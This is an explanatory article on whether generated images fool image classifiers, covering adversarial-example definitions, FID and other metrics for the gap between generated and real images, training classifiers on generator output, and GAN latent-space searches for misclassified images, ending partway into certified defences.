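# Can generated images fool image classifiers, and what does this show about the gap between generated and real data?

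## What counts as fooling a classifier with a generated image?

Image classifiers are programs that name what a picture shows, and image generators are programs that produce new pictures. Classifiers sometimes mislabel generated pictures that people recognise easily. For example, in *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) gave the generator Stable Diffusion a text prompt to produce a picture of a bench standing in a swimming pool. CLIP ViT-L/14, a widely used classifier that matches images to short texts, labels the picture "swimming trunks". Researchers have collected thousands of such images since 2018, partly to find weak spots in classifiers and partly to learn how far generated images still differ from photographs. These images are hard to interpret because the error may come from either the classifier or the generator.

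### Classifiers and generators

A recognition classifier takes the pixels of an image and outputs one label from a list, usually with a confidence between 0 and 1. Engineers typically train it on photographs that people have labelled, adjusting the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The standard collection is ImageNet, whose 2012 version holds 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. A real-vs-generated classifier instead outputs only whether an image is real or came from a generator.

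A generator turns a vector of random numbers, called a latent code, into an image. Many generators also accept a class label or a text prompt, so a user can request a bench and get a different bench from each code.

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained a generator against a second network, the discriminator, and this pairing is a generative adversarial network, or GAN. They compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. The discriminator receives real and generated images and outputs, for each, the probability that it is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them. Write p(x) for the probability density of an image x among real images, and q(x) for its density among the generator's images. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs

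p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

If the generator reproduces the real distribution exactly, q equals p and the formula gives 1/2 for every image, so even the best discriminator can only guess. Goodfellow and colleagues proved this for networks of unlimited capacity. Actual GANs don't match the real distribution exactly, for instance when many latent codes produce only a few similar images.

Diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, are trained without an opposing network. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) starts from a process that adds a little random noise to a photograph 1,000 times, until only static remains. In training, a network receives a photograph mixed with a known amount of noise and predicts that noise. The loss is the squared difference between the true and predicted noise. To make a new image, the procedure starts from pure static, which contains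 as many numbers as the finished image, and runs the steps backwards. Each step removes part of the predicted noise and, except for the last, adds a little fresh noise. In models that accept a prompt, the text influences the prediction at every step.

### The intended label, the human label and the prediction

The intended label of a generated image is the class the user requested, here "bench". The human label is the class people assign when they look at the image, and the predicted label is the classifier's output. Generators do not always draw what the prompt describes, so the intended label is only an estimate of the human label.

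In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) got the human label for each image by showing it to five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and taking the majority vote. Workers could click "N/A" if an image did not look legitimate or belonged to no class. On ordinary handwritten digits, 99.6% of the majority votes matched the known labels, so the voting itself introduced very little error.

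Suppose a user asks an image generator for a bench and the classifier labels the result "swimming trunks". To tell what went wrong, we need to know what people see in the image. The actual ImageNet-D picture belongs in the top row of this table, and the other rows are hypothetical.

| Intended label | Human label | Predicted label | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| bench | bench | swimming trunks | The classifier mislabelled a good image |
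| bench | swimming trunks | swimming trunks | The generator drew the wrong object; the classifier is right |
| bench | towel | swimming trunks | The generator drew the wrong object and the classifier mislabelled it |
| bench | none (people cannot tell) | swimming trunks | The generator made an unusable image; there is no correct label to compare |

Comparing predictions only with intended labels counts all four rows as classifier errors. It also misses some errors. If the generator is asked for a bench but draws swimming trunks, and the classifier outputs "bench", the classifier is wrong even though its output matches the intended label.

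This matters much more for some classes than for others. Song and colleagues used a GAN to generate digits that two classifiers labeled as something other than the intended digit. Human workers confirmed the intended digit in 86.6% of the images made against one classifier and 88.8% of those made against the other. For the digit 1, they confirmed only 48.3% and 57.3%.

A majority of five is a fairly lenient standard. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which classifiers must tell birds from bicycles. An image counts only if every human judge agrees that it is unambiguously one or the other. The classifier may abstain, and it loses only if it gives the wrong class with high confidence. These rules exclude borderline pictures that a classifier could reasonably be unsure about. Neither procedure works well for a picture with two correct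 labels, such as swimming trunks draped over a bench, so careful test sets leave these out.

### Three sets of adversarial examples

Loosely, an adversarial example is an input that a classifier mislabels but people label easily. Song and colleagues made this precise, writing o(x) for the label people give an image x and f(x) for the classifier's prediction. The function f labels any grid of pixels, while o is defined only on a smaller set O, the images that look realistic to people.

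The older and narrower notion is the perturbation-based adversarial example. Let T be a set of test images, ‖x − x′‖ a measure of how much two images differ pixel by pixel, and ε a small limit. The set is then

A perturbation-based adversarial example is an image x that the classifier f gets wrong, even though x is within a distance ε of a test image x′ that has the same true label and that f classifies correctly. If T is the set of test images, O is the set of images that have a true label, and o(x) is the true label of x, then the set of these examples is Aₚ = { x in O : some x′ in T has ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x) }.

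An image x fools the classifier if it differs by at most ε from an image x′ that the classifier gets right, and people still see the same thing in it but the classifier outputs something else. The limit ε is largely for convenience. If the change is small enough, the label of x′ also applies to x, so people don't have to label x separately.

An unrestricted adversarial example needs no starting image:

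Aᵤ = { x in O : o(x) ≠ f(x) }.

Every member of Aₚ is also in Aᵤ. Song and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two sets with traffic signs. An attacker could put stickers on an existing stop sign, or make a new, smaller sign in a different font that drivers still read as a stop sign. A defence that protects only against small changes to known images is not guaranteed to work against the new sign.

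A photograph, a painting or a GAN image can belong to Aᵤ, because the definition doesn't depend on how an image was made. A generator is a practical way to find members of the set. If every image from a generator looked legitimate and showed the requested class, the intended label would always match the human label, and a search would not need human judges. A 2018 GAN fell far short of this, as its images of the digit 1 show.

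Some members of Aᵤ are natural adversarial examples, which are unaltered real photographs that a classifier gets wrong. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) describes ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 such photographs in 200 ImageNet classes, selected because a common classifier, ResNet-50, failed on them. The graduate students who checked the photographs were right about 90% of the time. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that relies on the ocean as a cue for "shark" and so may fail on a shark lying on sand. It formally treats natural errors as perturbation-based errors with a perturbation of zero. Song and colleagues' definition of perturbation-based examples is more useful here because it requires a starting image that the classifier got right. It therefore excludes photographs that fooled the classifier from the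 outset, which are a different kind of evidence.

### Other things people mean by "fool"

So far, "fooling" has meant that a classifier assigns the wrong class to a recognisable object. The word has two other common uses in this literature, and we can infer little about one kind of fooling from results about another.

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced unrecognisable images that AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet classifier of the time, labelled with near certainty. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly mutates an image at random and keeps the mutant if the classifier's confidence in some class rises. When they mutated pixels independently, the median confidence was only about 22% after 20,000 rounds, though 45 classes reached 99%. Mutating small networks that draw regular patterns worked far better, with a median of 88% after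 5,000 rounds and many images above 99.99%. These patterns shared features with the classes they were labelled as. The "starfish" image had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that evolution needs to produce only the features that distinguish a class, not the rest of the object. *SPOOF* (2025) reports that several classifiers can still be fooled, with high confidence, by images in which almost every pixel is blank.

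These patterns are not adversarial examples under the definitions of Song and colleagues, because they have no human label for the prediction to contradict. They show that high confidence is poor evidence that an object is present, but they don't show whether the classifier can name an object that is plainly there.

"Fooling" can also mean that a person, or a real-vs-generated classifier, takes a generated image for a photograph. Human performance varies widely with the material. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, tested 165 people on a mix of real pictures and deliberately difficult ones from the generator Midjourney, and they were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. In the portrait experiment that *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) re-analyses, people correctly identified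 85.7% of the photographs and 84.7% of the generated faces. They did better on faces from Imagen 3 (88.9%) than on those from ChatGPT-4o (80.4%). *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) calls detection a moving target, since generators improve while viewers learn new cues. A figure for human accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the generator and the date.

A generated image can pass as real without causing a wrong class, and the reverse is also possible. A generated portrait that nobody can tell from a photograph may get the correct label from every recognition classifier. Someone may see at once that the bench in the pool is artificial and still have no doubt that it is a bench.

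### The gap between generated and real images

A distribution gap is any difference between p, the probability that the real world produces a given image, and q, the probability that a generator produces it. For example, the generator may leave traces in the pixels that no camera leaves. It may also omit things that photographs often show, or produce the same kinds of scene in different proportions.

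The usual measure is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. It works on two sets of images, typically a real set and 50,000 generated images. Each image goes through Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, and the numbers in one of its last layers (2,048 per image) serve as a description of the content. If the first set has mean m₁ and covariance matrix C₁ in these numbers, and the second has m₂ and C₂, then

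FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower means more alike. Two sets with equal means and covariances score zero even if they differ in other respects.

FID measures difference from a reference set, but people often misread it as a measure of realism. Hendrycks and colleagues found an FID of about 0.99 between ImageNet's own validation and test photographs, and of about 50 between ImageNet-A and either of them, although all the images are real photographs. A lower FID also doesn't mean that individual pictures are better. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, compared Stable Diffusion 1.5's images with the photographs in the COCO dataset. More denoising steps improved the pictures according to ImageReward, which scores individual images, but made FID worse. Two thirds of the increase in FID lay along a single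 direction in the 2,048 numbers, from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of one subject. The generator was drifting towards tidier compositions than COCO contains, which could not be seen from the FID figure alone.

The relevant kind of gap for a classifier is covariate shift, in which the images change but the correct label of any given image stays the same. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) is the usual source for the idea, which was meant for cases such as surveys whose respondents differ from the whole population. Moving from photographs to generated images fits the definition if "correct label" means the human label, because people's answer depends on the picture and not on its source. It doesn't fit if "correct label" means the intended label, because a generator that draws trunks when the prompt requests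 a bench has also changed the relation between image and label.

Song and colleagues attribute both perturbation-based and unrestricted adversarial examples to classifiers' vulnerability to covariate shift, since ordinary training gives no guarantee for images from another distribution. But a shift cannot produce errors by itself. Take only images that have a human label, draw them at random, and compare the classifier's two error rates:

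error on generated images − error on real images = the sum over all x of (q(x) − p(x)) × [1 if f(x) ≠ o(x), otherwise 0].

The first factor is zero everywhere if the generator matches the real distribution, and the second is zero everywhere if the classifier is never wrong. A higher error rate on generated images than on real ones therefore requires both a gap between the two distributions and a fallible classifier. A single image found by searching gives even less information, because it proves only that f is wrong at one point, which may be rare under both p and q.

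It is still unclear why CLIP mislabels the bench. CLIP may treat the pool as evidence for swimming trunks, in which case it should also fail on photographs of benches in pools. Or Stable Diffusion may render benches in a way that people overlook and that CLIP's training images never contained, in which case CLIP should label a photograph of the same scene correctly. Both explanations predict the same wrong label for this picture, so we can't tell from it alone which is right.

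## How do classifiers fare on generated images that nobody has selected?

The bench in the swimming pool belongs to a test set whose makers selected pictures that classifiers get wrong, so it doesn't show how common such errors are. To measure that, researchers take every image that a generator produces for a list of classes and count how often a classifier's answer matches the requested class. A classifier trained on photographs names most images from recent generators correctly. But classifiers trained on those images do badly on photographs, and several of the newest generators produce worse training data than one from 2022.

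### Testing in both directions

In the real-to-generated test, researchers train a classifier on photographs and measure its accuracy on generated images, counting the intended label as correct. In the generated-to-real test, they train a classifier on generated images and measure its accuracy on photographs. Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari (2018) named these scores GAN-test and GAN-train, respectively, in *How good is my GAN?*

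The real-to-generated test scores each image separately. The score drops if the generator produces unrecognisable images or images of the wrong class, but not if its images lack variety. A generator that had memorised one good photograph per class, and produced nothing else, would score close to 100%.

A generator that produces only one tabby cat will score badly on the generated-to-real test, because a classifier trained on its images will fail to recognize most other tabby cats. Ugly or mislabeled training images also lower the score. Missing variety is the likely cause when a generator does well on the real-to-generated test but badly on the generated-to-real test.

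Shmelkov and colleagues checked this reading by damaging real photographs in known ways and treating them as a generator's output. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. When they added slight noise to all the training pictures, GAN-test was 95% and GAN-train was 91%. When they used only a random 5,000 of the noisy pictures, GAN-test stayed at 95%, but GAN-train dropped to 80%. FID rose only slightly, from 27.1 to 29.6.

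Harsher noise, which replaced between 1% and 20% of the pixels in each picture, had the opposite effect. GAN-train hardly changed, while GAN-test fell from 82% to 15%. A classifier trained on the speckled pictures could still recognise clean ones, so the speckled pictures must have shown their classes well enough to learn from, even though the classifier trained on clean pictures couldn't recognise them. A low score in the real-to-generated test may therefore result from a fragile classifier, and finding out requires human labels.

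Training a new classifier for every generator takes a lot of compute, so some researchers replace the generated-to-real test with a direct measure of variety. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now* (2023) describes a procedure that generates 50 images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and labels them with a classifier that is 86.2% accurate on photographs. To measure "recognizability", the procedure averages over the classes a score that penalises both missed images and false alarms. It measures diversity by how widely the images of each class spread out in the classifier's internal features.

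### Early results with GANs

In *A Classification-Based Study of Covariate Shift in GAN Distributions*, Santurkar, Schmidt and Madry (2018) tested five GANs using celebrity faces from the CelebA dataset and indoor scenes from the LSUN dataset. For one task, they trained one copy of each GAN on smiling faces and another on unsmiling faces, and gave each generated face the class of the GAN that made it as a default label. A classifier trained on photographs then labeled the generated faces. It agreed with the default label on 93.3% to 98.4% of them, depending on the GAN, compared with 92.4% accuracy on real test photographs. For bedrooms and kitchens, agreement on generated scenes was 84.2% to 94.1%, lower than the 98.2% accuracy on real ones.

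The faces looked excellent by this measure, so Santurkar and colleagues next tested variety. A generator can lose variety through mode collapse, in which it produces some kinds of image far too often and neglects others. To measure this, they trained each GAN without labels on a dataset with equal numbers of every class, then sorted its output with a classifier trained on the real data. A faithful generator would produce the classes in equal numbers, but none of the five did. The counts looked fairly balanced with three classes of LSUN scene, but some classes nearly vanished when there were five. The most common class often changed during training, and training for longer did not fix the imbalance.

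The other kind of loss, which they named boundary distortion, is harder to see. The generator covers a class but omits its unusual members, near the border with another class. They showed this first with plain numbers instead of images. The true data varied equally in 75 directions, while a GAN's imitation varied widely in some directions and very little in others. A classifier trained on such data can put the border in the wrong place because the data lacks the cases that would correct it.

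To measure the damage on faces, they trained classifiers to separate smiling from unsmiling faces and tested them on photographs, where guessing gets 50%:

| Training images | Simple linear classifier | Deep network (ResNet) |
|---|---|---|
| 156,160 photographs | 85.6% | 92.4% |
| About 150 of those photographs | 76.2% | 71.2% |
| GAN images, as many as the full real set | 69.5% to 83.4% | 55.8% to 65.3% |

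Santurkar and colleagues concluded that training on GAN images worked about as well as training on a set of real images at least 100 times smaller. Using ten times as many GAN images made little difference to their linear classifier.

I trust the linear column more than the deep one. A separate GAN made each class, and each GAN may leave faint traces in the pixels. A deep network could then fit the training images perfectly by learning which GAN made them, without using the mouth. That would ruin its accuracy on photographs even if the generated faces were as varied as real ones.

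Shmelkov and colleagues used single generators that accept a class label, which makes this shortcut less likely. Their best GAN, called SNGAN, gave these accuracies on datasets of increasing difficulty:

| Dataset | Trained and tested on real images | GAN-test (real to generated) | GAN-train (generated to real) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.3% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.8% | 87.3% | 82.2% |
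| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 69.4% | 59.4% | 45.0% |
| ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels | 59.1% | 39.5% | 9.3% |

On digits, the GAN appeared to copy the real data perfectly. On ImageNet, a classifier trained on photographs recognised 39.5% of the generated images, but a classifier trained on generated images recognised only 9.3% of photographs. Human judges were little help in comparing such generators. Five people who were asked to pick the more realistic of two generated CIFAR-100 images showed no reliable preference between SNGAN and a rival, although a classifier trained on real images recognised only 4.3% of the rival's images (its GAN-test score).

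A year later GANs produced much better pictures. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, studied BigGAN-deep, then among the best. They replaced every ImageNet training photograph with a generated image of the same class, trained a ResNet-50 on these images and tested it on real photographs. They call its accuracy the Classification Accuracy Score. At 256 by 256 pixels it was 42.65%, against 73.09% for a ResNet-50 trained on photographs, a relative drop of 41.6%. When the classifiers were allowed five guesses, the figures were 65.92% and 91.47%, a relative drop of 27.9%. (The paper's abstract swaps the two drops.) The drop varied widely between classes. The classifier trained on BigGAN images got every photograph of balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners and spatulas wrong, but did slightly better on red foxes and strawberries than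 the one trained on photographs.

BigGAN also has a setting, called truncation, that trades variety for quality by keeping the latent codes close to their average. Ravuri and Vinyals varied this setting on the same generator and recorded the Inception Score, which is high when a classifier trained on photographs labels each image confidently and the labels are spread over many classes. Under the tightest truncation, the Inception Score was 339, higher than the 332 of real ImageNet photographs, but a classifier trained on these generated images labeled only 5.1% of real photographs correctly. Loosening the truncation cut the Inception Score to 109 and raised the accuracy to 42.65%.

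A high Classification Accuracy Score doesn't prove that a generator is good either. Ravuri and Vinyals describe a generator that produces perfect samples some of the time and pure noise otherwise. A classifier trained on its output could still do very well on photographs, since no photograph looks like the noise. A generator that memorised its training set would also score as well as the training set itself.

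The gap has since almost closed on simple data. *Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a score of 91.0% on CIFAR-10 for images from the diffusion model ADM, compared with 92.5% for real training images.

### Text-to-image models from 2022 to 2025

Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, tested that expectation on thirteen openly available text-to-image models. They picked 200 ImageNet classes and had each model generate 500 images per class, 100,000 in all, with only the class name as the prompt. For each set they trained a new ResNet-50 and tested it on 10,000 real photographs. The table gives seven of the thirteen:

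| Source of the training images | Release | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on further images from the same source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | – | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2023 | 30.5% | 51.6% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
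| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

Newer models generally produced worse training images. The oldest model was the best source and one of the newest was the worst. Adamkiewicz and colleagues describe the decline as consistent, which is a little too strong, because Stable Diffusion 3.0 beat both models from 2023, and some of the lowest scores came from "turbo" versions, which take four denoising steps instead of 50. Models that follow prompts more faithfully tended to produce worse training sets, and this held for all four classifier designs in the study. The decline also appeared in smaller experiments on locating objects and tracing their outlines.

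The last column of the table covers classifiers trained on a generator's images and tested on more images from that generator. It shows that the classifiers did learn from their training images. Adamkiewicz and colleagues separately tested a ResNet-50 trained on photographs on generated images, which bears most directly on whether such images fool classifiers. It classified them well, and generally did better on images from newer models. If someone asks a recent generator for a tabby cat and takes whatever it produces, an ordinary classifier will usually label the image "tabby cat".

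These images are easy to recognise, but they are much less messy than the photographs in ImageNet. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that newer models tend to put the main object in the centre of the frame, clearly visible, against a plain or blurred background. A classifier trained on such images has few examples from which to learn to recognise, say, a bucket half hidden in a garage.

Accuracy on photographs rose in a second round that used more detailed prompts. A language model described each real training photograph in two or three sentences, and the generators received the class name followed by that description. One prompt asked for a golden retriever in profile, wearing a collar with a paw-print tag, in falling snow. Newer models in particular needed the descriptions to produce useful training data. These models can therefore draw much of the variety that is missing when the prompt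 is just "golden retriever". Because the probability q of an image depends on the prompts as well as on the model, a text-to-image model has no single distribution gap.

As Adamkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge, the descriptions are also a best case. They come from the photographs the generated images are meant to replace, and anyone who has those photographs could train on them directly.

### Measuring variety with density and coverage

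To check that variety was really the problem, Adamkiewicz and colleagues used two measures from Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*. As with FID, a trained network first turns every image into a list of numbers, which places it as a point in a space where similar images lie close together. Around each real image, draw a sphere just large enough to reach its k-th nearest real neighbour. The sphere is small where real images are crowded and large where they are sparse. With N real and M generated images, the measures are

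density = (1 / kM) × the sum, over all generated images, of the number of spheres that contain the image,

coverage = (1 / N) × the number of spheres that contain at least one generated image.

Density is high when generated images lie where real ones are common. Coverage is the share of real images that have a generated image nearby. Naeem and colleagues proved that if the two distributions are identical, the expected density is exactly 1 and the expected coverage approaches 1 − 1/2ᵏ as the sets grow. With k = 5 and 10,000 images in each set, the expected coverage is about 0.97.

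Suppose a generator returns the same excellent picture of a dog every time, and the picture lies inside the spheres of 10 real images out of 10,000. With k = 5, the density is 10/5 = 2, twice what a perfect generator would get. The coverage is 10/10,000, or 0.1%. High density with low coverage therefore indicates a generator that makes typical images and little else.

Many of the models that did badly as sources of training data had this profile when prompted with class names. Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion XL and Sana scored low on both density and coverage, so their images as a whole differed from the photographs. Stable Diffusion XL, for example, tends towards an artistic style when the prompt doesn't specify one. Detailed descriptions raised coverage and lowered density, most of all for the models that had done worst with class names. Across the models, classifiers trained on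 images with higher coverage and lower density tended to be more accurate on photographs.

Coverage is more trustworthy than density here. *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) found density unreliable as the number of samples grows, and Adamkiewicz and colleagues used 100,000. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) proposes a corrected version because a few odd photographs among the real images can inflate density. An odd photograph has no close neighbours, so its sphere is huge and includes generated images that resemble nothing real.

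### Texture and fine detail

Differences in scene variety account for only part of the gap. Adamkiewicz and colleagues repeated the generated-to-real test on altered images to find out which kinds of visual information the generators get wrong. In one version they converted all images to depth maps, which keep shapes but discard colour and surface texture. In another they used a classifier limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are large enough to show texture but too small to show shape. They also filtered images to keep either the coarse or the fine detail.

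The shortfall against real training data was smallest for depth maps, larger for full images, and largest for texture patches. Similarly, the generated images were closer to photographs in coarse detail than in fine detail. The long descriptions improved shapes and coarse detail but did almost nothing for texture, so poor texture is a second fault that better prompting doesn't fix.

Some of the damage to fine detail happens late in generation. Stable Diffusion and Flux work on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder network then expands into pixels. Adamkiewicz and colleagues compressed and expanded real photographs with Stable Diffusion 1.5's own networks, trained a classifier on the results and tested it on untouched photographs. Accuracy fell from 73.0% to 70.5%, and from 51.6% to 37.6% in the version with only fine detail. Compression therefore accounts for only 2.5 of the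 27.5 points by which Stable Diffusion 1.5's images trail photographs as training data.

### What high accuracy on generated images leaves open

If generated images and photographs had the same distribution, a classifier would have the same error rate on both, by the equation at the end of the previous section. A lower error rate on generated images is therefore as much evidence of a gap as a higher one. It means that the generator produces too few of the images that the classifier tends to misclassify. So high accuracy in the real-to-generated test doesn't show that generated images are like photographs. Equal error rates don't show this either, since too many hard images of one kind can cancel out too few of another.

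Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) tested an extreme case in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* They described photographs of big cats and bears and had four recent generators, including FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image, recreate them from the descriptions. They then deliberately trained a classifier on generated images with correct labels and photographs with inverted labels. It was wrong on at most 0.5% of generated test images and on as many as 99.25% of real ones, so a test on generated images alone would have made it look nearly perfect. This result is possible only because generated and real images differ in some way that a network can detect, even when their content is the same.

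Odunlami and colleagues point out that nobody would end up with such a classifier by accident. They also trained 90 ordinary networks on generated images, and the ones that made fewer errors on generated test images generally made fewer on photographs too. For Qwen-Image, error on generated images accounted for up to 92% of the variation in error on photographs.

This is compatible with the results of Adamkiewicz and colleagues, whose Qwen-Image classifier scored 97.9% on generated images and 9.9% on photographs. Odunlami and colleagues compared different networks on the same generator, and a better network is better at classifying both generated images and photographs. When generators are compared instead, the score can be higher for one generator just because its images are easier to classify. Accuracy on generated images is therefore a fair guide for choosing between classifiers, but a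 poor one for choosing between generators or predicting how often a classifier will err on photographs.

Some of a classifier's errors on generated images are the fault of the images. In *Synthetic Melanoma Image Generation and Evaluation Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026), a classifier trained on real skin images recognised 83% of 1,000 randomly drawn GAN images of melanoma. The other 17% may be bad images of melanoma or good ones that the classifier missed, and the accuracy alone doesn't show which.

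The same uncertainty matters more at scale. Suppose a classifier's answer matches the intended label on 95% of a million unselected images, leaving 50,000 mismatches. Suppose also that people would give 3% of the images, or 30,000, a different label from the intended one because the generator drew the wrong thing. If the classifier labelled all 30,000 correctly, they account for 30,000 of the mismatches, and only the other 20,000 are its own errors. If it gave all 30,000 the intended label, those errors were counted as matches, and it made 80,000 errors in total.

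In this example, showing people only the mismatches would take much less work than showing them a million images, and it would find at least 20,000 genuine classifier errors. That is about one error for every 50 images sampled, without any search, and more than twice the number of photographs in ImageNet-A.

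## How can a GAN be searched for images that a classifier gets wrong?

Random sampling finds a good classifier's errors slowly, because the classifier labels most of the images correctly. A search speeds this up by adjusting the generator's input, or the generator itself, until the classifier gives a wrong answer. Researchers developed the main methods for GANs between 2017 and 2020 and tested them largely on handwritten digits, house numbers and faces. They found recognisable images that fool even classifiers built to resist small pixel changes. A search keeps only images whose predicted label differs from the intended one, so the important measure is how many of these images people still assign to the intended class.

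### Starting from a real image

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, searched for misclassified images near a real one. They trained a GAN's generator G and then an inverter I, a network that estimates an image's latent code. They trained the inverter to reduce both the difference between an image x and its reconstruction G(I(x)) and the difference between a random code and the inverter's estimate of that code from the generated image.

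The search begins at the code I(x). It draws 5,000 random codes very close to this point, generates an image from each and runs the classifier on them all. If no label changes, the search widens the range by 0.01 and tries again. Once some labels change, it keeps the image whose code lies nearest to the start:

x* = G(z*), where z* is the code z that minimises ‖z − I(x)‖ subject to f(G(z)) ≠ f(x).

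This search needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works on classifiers that aren't neural networks. Another version starts with a wide range and repeatedly narrows it, which takes about a quarter of the time.

Changing the code alters the image's content rather than adding noise to it. For one digit, a slightly thicker bottom stroke and a thinner stroke above it were enough to make a classifier label it "2". For a 5, a fainter vertical stroke made LeNet, an early digit-recognition network, label it "3".

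The condition f(G(z)) ≠ f(x) requires only that the classifier's prediction change, so the label a human would give may change too. Zhao and colleagues also ran the search on photographs of churches and towers. The search changed the prediction from "church" to "tower" by sharpening roofs, narrowing buildings and, in one picture, replacing a tree with a tower. A classifier that labels the result "tower" may be right. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that large changes to the code sometimes produce an image of a different class.

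The human evaluation covered only 20 digits, with 13 responses to each question. Respondents judged that 88% of the images made to fool a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) looked handwritten, compared with 71% of those made to fool LeNet. The questions asked how natural the images looked and how similar they were to the original, which is not enough to establish what label a person would give them.

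The search had to move farther in the latent space to change LeNet's answer than to change the random forest's, an average distance of 1.61 compared with 1.24. LeNet was also more accurate on real digits, at 98.71% compared with 90.45%. Across 80 classifiers, the more accurate ones generally required larger moves. This makes the distance a useful measure of robustness, but the images found for the best classifiers are the least trustworthy, because a longer move is more likely to change what the image shows.

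### Starting from a random code

Song and colleagues did without the real image and used human votes to decide the label. They used an auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN), whose generator g takes a class label as well as a latent code. An additional network, the auxiliary classifier c, is trained to predict the class of real and generated images. The generator's training loss falls when c predicts the requested class, so g learns to produce images that match the label.

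To find an image that people read as a 5 and the classifier f labels "3", the procedure draws a random code z⁰ and generates a 5 from it. It then changes the code step by step to reduce the loss

L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂,

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each term and

L₀ = −log f(3 | image),

L₁ = the average over all numbers in the code of max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0),

L₂ = −log c(5 | image).

L₀ falls as f's confidence that the image is a 3 rises, from 4.6 at 1% confidence to 0.1 at 90%. If any wrong answer is acceptable, a variant of this term covers every wrong digit instead of only the 3.

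L₁ keeps the code near its starting point. With ε = 0.1, as in the digit experiments, each number in the code can move by up to 0.1 without adding to the sum, and a move of 0.5 adds 0.4. Song and colleagues included this term to vary the images, since the search might otherwise end at the same image of a 5 every time.

L₂ is small when the auxiliary classifier c still labels the picture a 5. If c makes different mistakes from f, as hoped, this label suggests that the picture really is a 5.

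Each step uses the gradient of L to change the code slightly in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Computing the gradient requires access to the inside of f. After 100 to 500 steps, the procedure keeps the image if f outputs "3", and otherwise starts again from a new random code. An optional version also adjusts faint noise added to the image, up to 0.3 per pixel for MNIST and 0.03 for colour pictures.

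The auxiliary classifier's label is weak evidence of the label a person would give. c and f learn from the same kind of labelled images, so they may share mistakes. If both would classify a clear 5 as a 3, L₂ steers the search away from that image, and the search misses a real weakness of f. If c classifies an image as a 5 but people read it as a 3, all three terms can be small even though f is right and c is wrong.

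Song and colleagues used this term only for house numbers and faces. They set its weight, λ₂, to zero in every MNIST experiment, including those behind the best-known results. The MNIST labels therefore depend on the generator's training and on the votes of five workers per image.

### What a certified defence promises

Song and colleagues first ran the search on two digit classifiers with certified defences, which come with a proof that no attack of a stated kind can raise the classifier's error above a stated limit. New attacks have defeated many uncertified defences soon after their publication.

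Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, trained a small network with one hidden layer that mislabels 4.2% of unaltered MNIST test digits. They proved that no attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), can raise this error above 35%.

The idea is easiest to see in a linear classifier with two classes. Let s(x) be the score of the wrong class minus the score of the right one, so that the answer is correct when s(x) is negative. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results. If each pixel changes by at most ε, then s can rise by at most ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + ...). The image is therefore safe whenever

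s(x) + ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + ...) < 0.

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so if the weights have an average size of 0.01 and ε is 0.1, s can rise by at most 0.784. A digit with s = −1 gets a certificate because s would stay below zero, but a digit with s = −0.5 does not, because s could rise above zero.

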